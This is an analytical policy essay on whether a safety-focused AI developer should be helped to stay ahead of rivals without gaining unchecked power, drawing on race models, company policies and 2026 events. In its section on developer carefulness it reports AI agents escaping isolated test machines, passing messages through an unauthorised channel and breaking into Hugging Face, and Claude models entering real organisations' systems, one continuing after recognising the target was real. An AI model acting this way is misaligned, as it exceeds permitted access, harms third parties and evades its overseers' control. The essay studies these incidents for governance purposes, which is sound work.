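# Keeping a careful AI developer ahead without concentrating power

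## Why safety and accountability can pull apart

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some of their leaders and many of their advisers believe that AI may soon match or exceed human ability at most intellectual work, and that a carelessly built system could do catastrophic damage. Many of them conclude that developers who take the danger seriously should stay ahead of those who do not. But customers, competitors and perhaps the government might lose control over a company that is far ahead in such a useful technology. Legislators, regulators, company directors, funders and voters must therefore decide whether to help a careful company stay ahead, and what to ask of it in return.

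A frontier developer is a company or project that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. A careful developer is a frontier developer that gives up speed or revenue to align, test and secure its models, in ways that outsiders can verify. The last condition matters because developers tend to describe themselves as careful. A developer's lead is the time, in months, that the next developer would need to match its best model, released or not. Power concentration means a few people gaining economic, political or coercive power that others can no longer check.

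### The argument, and who disputes it

1. Advanced AI could do catastrophic harm if it is misaligned.
2. Only some developers can align it, or will take the trouble to.
3. A developer with rivals close behind has less time for care.
4. So the careful developers should stay ahead.
5. But whoever stays ahead gains power that others may be unable to check.

Someone can accept all five lines without contradiction, but acting on them together is difficult because a leader has time for safety work during the same months when nobody can compete with it.

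The fear of catastrophe starts from the difficulty of supervising a system more capable than its supervisors. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compares this to chess, where a novice cannot spot a grandmaster's bad moves. Many writers add that a capable AI would tend to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad questions whether the formal results behind that claim establish it. If Thorstad is right, one of the main reasons to fear catastrophe is weaker, but a system that people rely on heavily could still make innocent mistakes where the stakes are very high.

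Nobody knows how hard it will be to align advanced AI, so it is unclear whether only some developers can do it. Anthropic described three possibilities in 2023 without committing to any of them. If existing training methods are already largely sufficient, most competent developers could succeed, and a careful leader would add little. If alignment is essentially impossible, the careful leader would fail too, and its best contribution would be to prove the danger and get everyone to stop. The argument for a lead is strong mainly in the intermediate case, where safety requires a large scientific effort that would succeed if someone undertook it.

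It is easier to observe whether only some developers *will* take trouble over safety. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results by the previous year. It also cites a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common technique for getting round safeguards, against 8% for American reference models. The gap is large, but the test measured whether models refuse bad users, not whether they have the right goals. The evidence also doesn't help rank the American companies against each other, because it compares Chinese labs with American ones. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in the conclusion.

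The claim about close rivals describes a race to the bottom, in which competition makes developers cut safety to keep up. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risks, Anthropic promises that if it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a "significant lead". Earlier versions set safeguards regardless of what rivals did. Anthropic says it changed this because if one developer paused while others continued, those "with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this has not yet happened, and that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too. Tying its firm promise to being ahead is good evidence of how Anthropic expects to behave under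 pressure, but weaker evidence that no developer could behave otherwise.

Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, accepts that racing is dangerous but rejects relying on a careful leader as the remedy. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) calls a handful of unencumbered companies racing for customers and investors a recipe for the worst outcomes, and points out that Anthropic is currently winning that race. In a companion newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is very concerned, but not enough to delay the company's sale of shares to the public. On this view, a careful leader's conscience and interests will eventually conflict, and nobody should base policy on the hope that they won't.

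Careful developers may also become less careful once they are near the front. In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site used by many people worried about AI risk, claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released models it described as advancing the frontier, and the critic found no clear acknowledgement that the policy had changed. Impressions given in private are hard to verify, but anyone who backs a developer because of its restraint should want a written commitment to it.

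The argument for staying ahead also overlooks an alternative. If the problem is a shortage of time, a rule that slows every developer would also provide time, without putting any one of them in the lead. Amodei (2026) has moved partway toward this position in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argues for pacing, or limiting how fast AI capabilities improve so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Pacing is difficult because somebody has to hold all developers to it, including those in other countries.

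Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks wide access can counter the power that a leading developer gains. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) contrasts a future in which a few companies control superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) with one in which people hold power in a decentralized way, and proposes putting general AI in as many hands as possible. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* notes that this contrast leaves out a landscape of many competing providers. The omission matters because even if everyone can use one company's powerful system, that company can still change it or switch it off. Altman writes that key decisions about AI should go through democratic processes and not rest with AI labs alone, but he doesn't explain how.

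### Market, political and coercive power

"Power" covers several things here, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

Market power is the ability to set terms because customers have no comparable alternative. Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (June 2026), argue that leading labs already exercise it when they decide who may use a model and under what conditions. Their example is Anthropic's restrictions on its Fable model, which drew a backlash from users.

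Political power is influence over the rules. Anthropic published the first version of its scaling policy in September 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. These frameworks became a foundation for laws in California and New York and for European rules. Anthropic (2026) lists this among the policy's successes. It may well have been good for the public, since the laws require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but it also meant that a company drafted an early version of the rules it later had to obey.

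AI companies come close to holding coercive power, the ability to compel people by force, when they supply those who have it. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that Anthropic refused in February 2026 to give the US administration unfettered access to its AI for military use. The administration labelled the company a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its assistant, Claude. OpenAI signed a deal with the Department of War on February 28. Anthropic's refusal mattered less because it had a close rival. Had it been the only supplier, its refusal would have been a private veto over part of a state's armed power, or the state would have had a strong motive to take the company over.

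### Where the dilemma came from

The worry about who will develop advanced AI first predates today's AI products. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly not stop developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. OpenAI started later that year.

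By September 2017, OpenAI's founders were negotiating a new corporate structure, and two of them, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, sent Musk and Altman a long email. The newsletter Internal Tech Emails published it from court records in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. Sutskever and Brockman wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, could create an AGI dictatorship, and the two agreed, but they had the same concern about Musk. The structure under discussion gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He said he did not intend to use it, but this did not reassure them, because he might change his mind once the company came close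 to AGI.

They also had questions for Altman, including why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. They admitted that they had not pressed the point about control earlier because they hoped for a financial return in two or three years. Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying.

These emails come from people who were bargaining over shares and titles and who admit their motives were mixed, but their reasoning holds up. OpenAI had set out to keep a rival from gaining unchecked control, and it came close to giving one of its own founders the same control. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* describes how the struggle ended with Altman as chief executive. Musk's later lawsuit, which brought the emails to light, did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit origins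 by becoming a for-profit company, because the jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late and did not rule on the merits (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI's 2018 Charter made promises about both safety and the concentration of power. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it, typically once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI also promised to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". The Charter said OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of capabilities itself, because advocacy alone would not be enough.

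These commitments can conflict. If OpenAI had kept its word and joined a safer rival just before AGI, the race between them would have ended, and one project would have had the staff, computers and methods of two. The Charter has no rule for who would then check that project, or who decides whether a rival is safety-conscious enough to deserve the help. The question has become less pressing at OpenAI because Altman's April 2026 principles do not repeat the promise to step aside, though the Charter remains on the company's website. The principles include a looser expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments and other AGI projects before proceeding further.

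*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's founding idea as a "Race to the Top", a competition in which a safer company's practices spread to its rivals. Other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them, and they have reason to, because engineers and customers prefer responsible firms. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and reports that those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so. He says explicitly that a Race to the Top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

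In the same essay, Amodei writes that a leading company pulls others upward with more force, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A footnote adds that a company that is not leading can still pull others upward to some extent. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own, and in late 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4, not Claude, was widely regarded as the strongest public model. If good practice can spread from second place, the race to the top is a much stronger argument for having a careful developer near the frontier than for keeping it in front.

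### Good motives and false choices

Outsiders see people who say they fear concentrated power but keep acquiring more of it. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), Richard Ngo, then working at OpenAI, calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to take actions that significantly increase its power, such as raising large sums, seeking influence inside governments and companies, and withholding research or model weights (a model's trained parameters). Ngo uses "structurally" to describe these actions without accusing anyone of selfishness, and grants that nobody gets much done without some power. But sincere and self-interested people would often take the same steps, so observers cannot tell them apart and resist both.

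The label is broad enough to cover both a company arguing for its own lead and a researcher who gains little personally by asking a government to restrain every developer. Still, the point about observers seems right. A careful developer cannot earn trust by explaining its intentions better, because a false explanation would sound the same. It can earn some by accepting limits that would seriously hinder a power-seeker. Ngo similarly advises working on legitimacy, by informing the public and building mechanisms that stop power from concentrating.

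Asawa and Gonzalez, writing as researchers who stayed in academia, think the debate is stuck between two bad outcomes. One camp wants to restrict powerful models to a few labs. The other suspects those labs of using fear to shut out competitors, and wants developers to publish their models' trained parameters (open weights) so that anyone can run and change the models. Asawa and Gonzalez accept both concerns but reject both remedies. Restricting access would make a few companies single points of failure for everyone who builds on them, and nobody yet knows how to enforce safeguards on a model once its weights are public.

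One proposal is to create well-funded public-interest institutions that work at the frontier themselves, train researchers and advise governments. Trusted outsiders could also study the inside of private models under rules that the labs do not control. The proposal likens this to medicine, where companies develop drugs but do not make the final decision on approving them.

They are right that there are options between the extremes, though they admit they cannot prescribe the exact design. The harder problem is that an institution needs more than knowledge to check the leader. If it understands the leader's models, it can warn the public about them, but to stop the leader it needs a regulator or a court behind it, or a rival that customers can turn to. The choice between unsafe AI and consolidated power may be false, but almost any design will still involve some trade-off between a leader's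 freedom to act and other people's ability to restrain it.

### The order of decisions

Anyone judging whether a careful developer deserves support should answer three questions in order, because an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary. The first is whether a lead would actually make AI safer. If the developer would spend the extra months on products, there is no safety gain to justify giving up accountability. The second is how much power the lead would give the developer, and what kind. The third is how many developers should be at the frontier at all.

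The terms are worth negotiating only after that. Some can be built into the company's ownership and board. Others need public authority. Karpf makes this point about the comparison between Anthropic's outside monitors and bank supervisors, who have an effect only because serious government penalties back them. The next questions are how far to let developers cooperate on safety without forming a cartel, and whether to go further and put the work into a consortium, a single project that several companies or states own and govern jointly. Sharing the gains comes late in the sequence, but developers have to promise it early, while they still need something from the public. The final decision is whether the terms on offer, taken together, justify allowing a lead that may be hard to take back.

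## Judging whether a careful developer's lead makes AI safer

A lead makes AI safer only if the developer in front is more careful than whoever would otherwise be there. The developer must also be far enough ahead to get some safety work done, and must use the extra time to do it.

The comparison with the next developer is easy to forget. On the discussion site LessWrong, StanislavKrym (2026) posted Anthropic's announcement of a training delay under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and a commenter gave some illustrative numbers. If things have an 80% chance of going well when your company builds advanced AI quickly, but only 60% when a rival does, then stopping alone is a bad bet. The numbers are guesses, but the argument depends entirely on the 20-point difference between them. If both companies would manage 70%, it doesn't matter for safety which of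 them is ahead.

### Whether the leader is careful

Outside ratings are one source of evidence. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that has campaigned for a pause in AI development, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. No company scored above a D on planning for existential risks. These grades are old for this field, and they rely heavily on what companies publish about themselves.

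Accidents are better evidence because nobody stages them. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models on computers it meant to keep off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got online anyway, passed messages to each other through an unauthorised channel, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human had directed them to do this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated independently. It found that roughly 700 agents (copies of a model working on tasks by themselves), rather than the one or two mentioned in earlier accounts, had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

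OpenAI had chances to catch this sooner. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, but the people leading the response did not know how significant those messages were. They fixed the immediate problem and the tests resumed. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in.

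OpenAI's next steps look more careful. It quarantined the model most responsible and delayed some of its most advanced training runs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman calling the incident the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI and two independent research organisations published their findings on the same day. So OpenAI gave up speed and let outsiders check its work, but only after something had gone badly wrong.

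OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs that found three cases where a Claude model had got into a real organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic hadn't noticed any of them, and neither had the two organisations it was able to contact. Anthropic and an outside testing company had misunderstood each other and left the test computers connected to the internet, but told the models they had no internet access. One older model recognised that its target was real and carried on, while the newest model stopped. The search missed a batch of records. SecurityWeek reports that these contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic found when gathering material for METR.

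Anthropic argues that its three original cases were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, and that OpenAI's models had to break out of their isolation, while Anthropic's used access that had been left open. This is a reasonable defence of the models but a weaker defence of the developer, because a careful developer should be good at running dangerous tests securely.

Counting incidents would be a misleading way to rank the two companies, because each searched its own records with its own methods. OpenAI's incident was clearly more serious. But both companies overlooked unauthorised intrusions by their own models for days or months, both then disclosed them, and Anthropic searched only because OpenAI had disclosed first. A claim that the leading American developers differ by 20 points in safety needs much stronger evidence than this. The incidents make a better case for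 requiring every developer to search and report than for backing one of them.

### How far ahead anyone is

In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He has good access to the facts, but he is also explaining why a six-week delay is a big sacrifice, and small gaps make the sacrifice look bigger.

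Public rankings can't establish which developer is ahead, because a developer's best model may be unreleased. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to sell. Someone judging OpenAI's position from its products in July would have missed it.

It's also unclear how much difference a month's lead makes. METR measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In November 2026 it reported that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours. At that rate, a developer with a three-month lead would have models that can do tasks about 1.8 times as long as its rivals' models can, and with a year's lead, ten times as long. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues,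 2026) reports that METR also estimated Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

When AI progresses quickly, a developer three months ahead may have a much better product than its rival, but its safety researchers still have only three months. Amodei writes in his September essay that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. Even if a developer used its entire three-month lead for this, it would have only a quarter of the shorter figure. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. If he is right, no developer's lead is nearly long enough.

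### What a lead buys in a race

Whether a careful developer spends its lead on safety depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do in the meantime. Several researchers have modeled this mathematically.

Most models of AI races start from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In it, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster, so if the winner chose 0.6, everyone faces a 40% chance of disaster.

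Armstrong and his colleagues use "enmity" for how much the teams mind losing to each other. A team values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 minus the enmity, and a disaster at 0. So a team with zero enmity doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 regards a rival's safe win as no better than a disaster.

If everyone can see everyone else's capability, the leader wants as much safety as it can have without letting the runner-up overtake it. The leader's safety is *s*, its lead is *d* and the enmity is *e*.

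1. To overtake, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. That is also what overtaking is worth to it.
2. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*.
3. So overtaking pays if *s* is greater than *d*/*e*.
4. The leader therefore sets its safety at *d*/*e*, or at 1 if the lead is large enough.

When rivals are fully hostile to each other's success (full enmity), a lead of 0.3 gives a 30% chance of avoiding disaster. Halving the enmity raises that chance to 60%, the same improvement as doubling the lead. In these terms, OpenAI's 2018 promise to assist a safer rival was a promise of low enmity, and it was worth having even if nobody expected to use it.

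Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. But when enmity is very low and each team knows only its own capability, a third team can reduce the risk slightly, because the best of three tends to be more skilled than the best of two and can be more cautious. Risk also falls when capabilities vary widely compared with what a team can gain by skimping on safety, since the leader is then usually far enough ahead to be safe.

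It helps if no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. The 67% and 83% then fall to 50% and 80%. A team that knows it is behind has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay in front. Without that knowledge, teams have less reason to do either.

No team in the model is naturally careful. All teams have the same enmity, and the leader is safer only because its lead gives it room to be. Teams also choose once and never react to each other, and only the winner's AI is dangerous. But the Hugging Face incident happened during the race and involved an AI that hadn't won it.

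### When rivals can respond

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed whenever they like. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, slower than a firm's full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Once it goes beyond that, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Racing means always going at full speed. Pacing means that firms that are level with each other advance only as fast as safety knowledge does.

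Each firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's capability at a smaller rate β. Let *g* be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed. Fudenberg and Koh sum up the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard, and look for equilibria, where neither firm would gain by changing its behaviour alone.

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), only racing is an equilibrium.
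- If it is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and universal racing isn't.

Profits grow at rate α − β when the firms advance side by side, and below the lower cutoff both firms find that growth worth the danger of racing. Above the upper cutoff, the danger is so great that a firm does better to slow down for a while, even if its rival doesn't and it gives up the full α.

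In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and safety progresses at half of full speed, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which is in the middle range between them. Both firms would be better off pacing. But if the leader expects its rival to race whatever happens, it earns 0.3396 times its initial profits by slowing down and 0.3448 times by racing straight away. Racing earns about 1.5% more, so a firm that cares only about profit will race.

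If the leader instead expects its rival to start pacing once they are level, it slows down and both end up safe. A careful leader could help a great deal by slowing first and making that expectation believable. But it can't both pace and stay ahead in this equilibrium, because the firm behind goes at full speed until it catches up. And if safety knowledge is too far behind to begin with, the leader never slows, because it would lose too much by waiting for that knowledge to catch up.

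Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patience all make pacing easier to sustain. This is a good argument for publishing safety research, because it could make restraint more attractive to rivals as well as to the publisher. But the firms in the model know how dangerous racing is, while real executives disagree about it. An executive who believes the danger is low will race, even where a better-informed one would not.

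Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide a new model until they deploy it. With an intermediate hazard, pacing continues only if rivals learn of the model soon enough. Otherwise a firm can speed up in secret and build a lasting lead before anyone responds. Armstrong and his colleagues find that knowledge makes the race worse, but their teams move only once, so a team that learns it is behind can only take more risk. When firms can respond to each other, knowing what a rival is doing lets them deter cheating. Real developers respond to each other constantly, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is probably the better guide. It is one reason to want embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a developer.

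### How much of the danger comes from the prize

Competing developers might go too fast for two reasons. Each wants the commercial prize for arriving early, and each bears only part of the danger it creates, since a catastrophe would hurt everyone. Gan (2026) tries to separate these two reasons in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

Gan models a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each put half their computing power into making AI more capable, 5% into safety research and the rest into serving customers. More time lets safety knowledge build up before the most dangerous stage, but also means more months with risky models. In the main scenario, the first effect is much larger. Gan compares the labs' race with a binding common rule that maximises their joint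 payoff.

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs compete, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the prize for speed lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. The prize's share is smaller if Gan first makes each lab count all the danger from its own research. That step lowers the risk to 33%, and removing the prize then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two causes multiply. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates finds every reward for speed three times as tempting. Averaged over both orders, the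 prize accounts for 65% of the gap and the shared danger for 35%.

These proportions depend on the starting risk. The 75% is a judgement from an AI Futures Project scenario, and Gan doesn't offer it as an estimate. If racing carries a 25% risk instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4%. The prize then accounts for 69% of the gap if Gan removes it first and 20% if Gan removes it second. The average is 44%, so on average the shared danger is the larger cause.

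The risk from racing also depends on other assumptions. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put exactly half their computing power into research, which builds in some of the prize's importance. Racing carries a 49% risk if the contest is half as decisive and an 81% risk if it is twice as decisive. The risk is 53% with two labs and 81% with four. If takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, or the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no strength of contest would lead labs to spend half their computing power on research. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%. Those surveys don't assume a fast takeoff, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but many experts may well think the danger is too low for this version of the model to apply.

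If every lab raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk from racing falls from 75% to only 54%, because the labs respond to the lower danger by racing faster. Safety research is worth funding, but a developer that increases both its safety budget and its speed loses some of the benefit.

In the other result, only one lab restrains itself. If it cuts capability research to 0.06% for the whole takeoff, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a reduction 27% as large as a common rule would achieve. Most of the reduction comes from the restrained lab no longer adding much danger of its own. By Gan's formulas, the risk would have fallen to about 61% even if the rivals hadn't slowed at all.

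### What a six-week delay bought

Anthropic tried a small amount of restraint in November 2026, when it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. (Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data.) Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, and that it was mainly to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to projects such as alignment.

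With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, six weeks of progress lengthens them by a factor of only about 1.3. If all progress had stopped for six weeks, the best models would be managing 21-hour tasks when they would otherwise have managed 27-hour ones. If Anthropic was three months ahead, a six-week pause would have used up almost half its lead.

But the AI Futures Project's modelling suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Very little work stopped, because pretraining is only one part of building a better model. Anthropic's researchers can still run smaller experiments, find better methods and improve existing models, then use what they learned when the big training run begins. Even slowing all of a developer's research is less effective than it looks. In Gan's model, halving the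 computing power for capability research lengthens takeoff only from 18 months to 22, partly because a developer that arrives later has more chips by then.

Anthropic has also said it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research. This may do more than the six-week concession, even though the wait is shorter. Lifland predicts that if the rule applied throughout takeoff, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and estimates that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays add up because the wait applies every time one model helps to build the next, but the total is small because researchers can carry on with the previous model,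 which is only slightly worse. Even a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months, well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

Anthropic's delay was meant to make its own next model safer, so it would be unfair to judge it only by those 2 to 3 days, which measure the effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. If 100 people worked on alignment for just the six weeks, they would put in more than 11 person-years of work. Better security would also help prevent theft of the model. These could be real gains, even if the rest of the world's timetable hardly changes.

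Outsiders can't yet tell whether the gains are real. Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post wonders whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and had other uses for its computers. Someone replied that a fake pause would be outrageous to announce so publicly, and that someone would probably blow the whistle. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had complained more generally about earlier slowdowns, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and that companies still seemed to lack serious preventative controls. A funder or regulator who wants to know whether Anthropic used its lead for safety should ask what the 100 people produced, and whether the new model met a standard that Anthropic had set before the delay began.

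### What coordination would change

One company's pause achieves so little because it barely changes rivals' incentives. They can keep working, and if they catch up, they gain some of the rewards. The company that paused knows this, so it keeps the pause short. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

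If all developers slow down by the same amount, they keep their relative positions. Each can then accept a year's delay that would be commercially disastrous if it slowed down alone. In Gan's main scenario, even a common rule limited to a year's delay lowers the risk more than one lab can by giving up almost all capability research for the whole takeoff.

Competition law may forbid developers from agreeing among themselves to slow down. They also need to know that the others are keeping their word, since a lab that secretly speeds up while its rivals wait gains more than it would in an open race. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic has said a pause would require the leading labs to take part and a credible way of showing that they had slowed. The same article quotes Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician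 who doubts that Anthropic really wants to slow down.

An American rule would also last only as long as America's lead over China. This is Lifland's main disagreement with Amodei, whose November essay discusses domestic rules much more than international ones. If safety needs an extra six months, American companies might find them without China's help, but they couldn't find many years. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard for an international deal. He would resume development only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the United States could without losing.

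### Whether a lead makes rivals race harder

A lead could harm safety instead of bringing the small benefit described so far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that when Anthropic races to superintelligence so that it can set a good example, other companies copy the racing as well as the example. If the example is "woefully inadequate", as Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's is, the race speeds up and the safety practices that spread still aren't enough.

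Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) make a similar argument about countries in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They don't think China is set on racing to superintelligence yet, but an American attempt to get there first could prompt it to start, and push both countries to lower their safety standards. If so, people who support an American lead because they fear a Chinese one may be helping to cause the race.

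One reply is that rivals would race anyway. This is partly true now, when so many companies have so much money at stake. But a lead can also create new rivals, since OpenAI itself began as a response to Google's lead.

A better reply is that a leader can use its position to ease competition. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but adds that at other times it doesn't. It is also uncertain whether rivals would respond well. In Gan's main scenario, a slight slowdown by one lab doesn't affect the others, and only a drastic one makes them slow down too. If the prize for winning were smaller relative to what the labs would have anyway, the others would respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

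The size of the lead probably matters more than the leader's intentions. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a runner-up who is far enough behind gains nothing by cutting corners, so the leader can take full safety precautions and still win. When the gap is small, the runner-up could win by cutting corners, so the leader must cut them too. Today's gaps of a few months look like the second case, because they encourage rivals and leave little time for safety research. On present evidence, whether a careful developer helps bring about a common rule matters more for safety than whether it gains another month. A much longer lead might end the race, but then no competitor would be close enough to restrain the winner.

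## Judging what power a lead would give

A lead of a few months in training AI models doesn't give anyone much power by itself. To escape outside control, a developer would have to use its better models to speed up its research, widen its lead, make products others can't do without and gain influence over governments, and eventually perhaps become able to defy them. Any of these steps could fail. Someone who supports a careful developer's lead is relying on at least one step failing or on rules to prevent one, and should know which of these they are relying on.

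### From better models to power

The process starts when AI does a large part of the research needed to build better AI. The developer with the best model then has the best researchers too, and they build a still better model. This speeds up progress a lot only if a shortage of researchers is what limits it. If the limit is mainly chips or the time needed to run experiments, extra AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for results. METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, which is consistent with AI already helping but doesn't prove it.

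The leader also has to speed up more than its rivals. If it is three months ahead and works twice as fast as the next developer, in six months it makes as much progress as its rival would in twelve, and its lead grows to nine months. If the leader is only 1.2 times as fast, it gains 2.4 months a year, which gives competitors and governments time to react. METR compared Anthropic with Anthropic's own past, not with OpenAI, so METR's estimate doesn't show that any gap is widening.

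A constant three-month lead could become more valuable if progress sped up. At November's pace, the leader's models can do tasks about 1.8 times as long as its rival's can. If time horizons doubled every 1.2 months, the same lead would let the leader's models do tasks 5.7 times as long.

Better models bring in more money if customers notice the difference. Someone who wants help with emails will often accept the second-best model at a lower price, but a bank defending itself against hackers may not. A leader becomes indispensable when nothing else is good enough, or when customers have built so much around its product that leaving would be expensive. It can then spend the extra revenue on chips for the next model.

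Selling a model exposes it to distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the first model's answers. A leading developer could avoid this by keeping its best model to itself and using it to design products, trade or do research. Outsiders would then find the developer harder to restrain, because customers can't punish a company that no longer depends on them.

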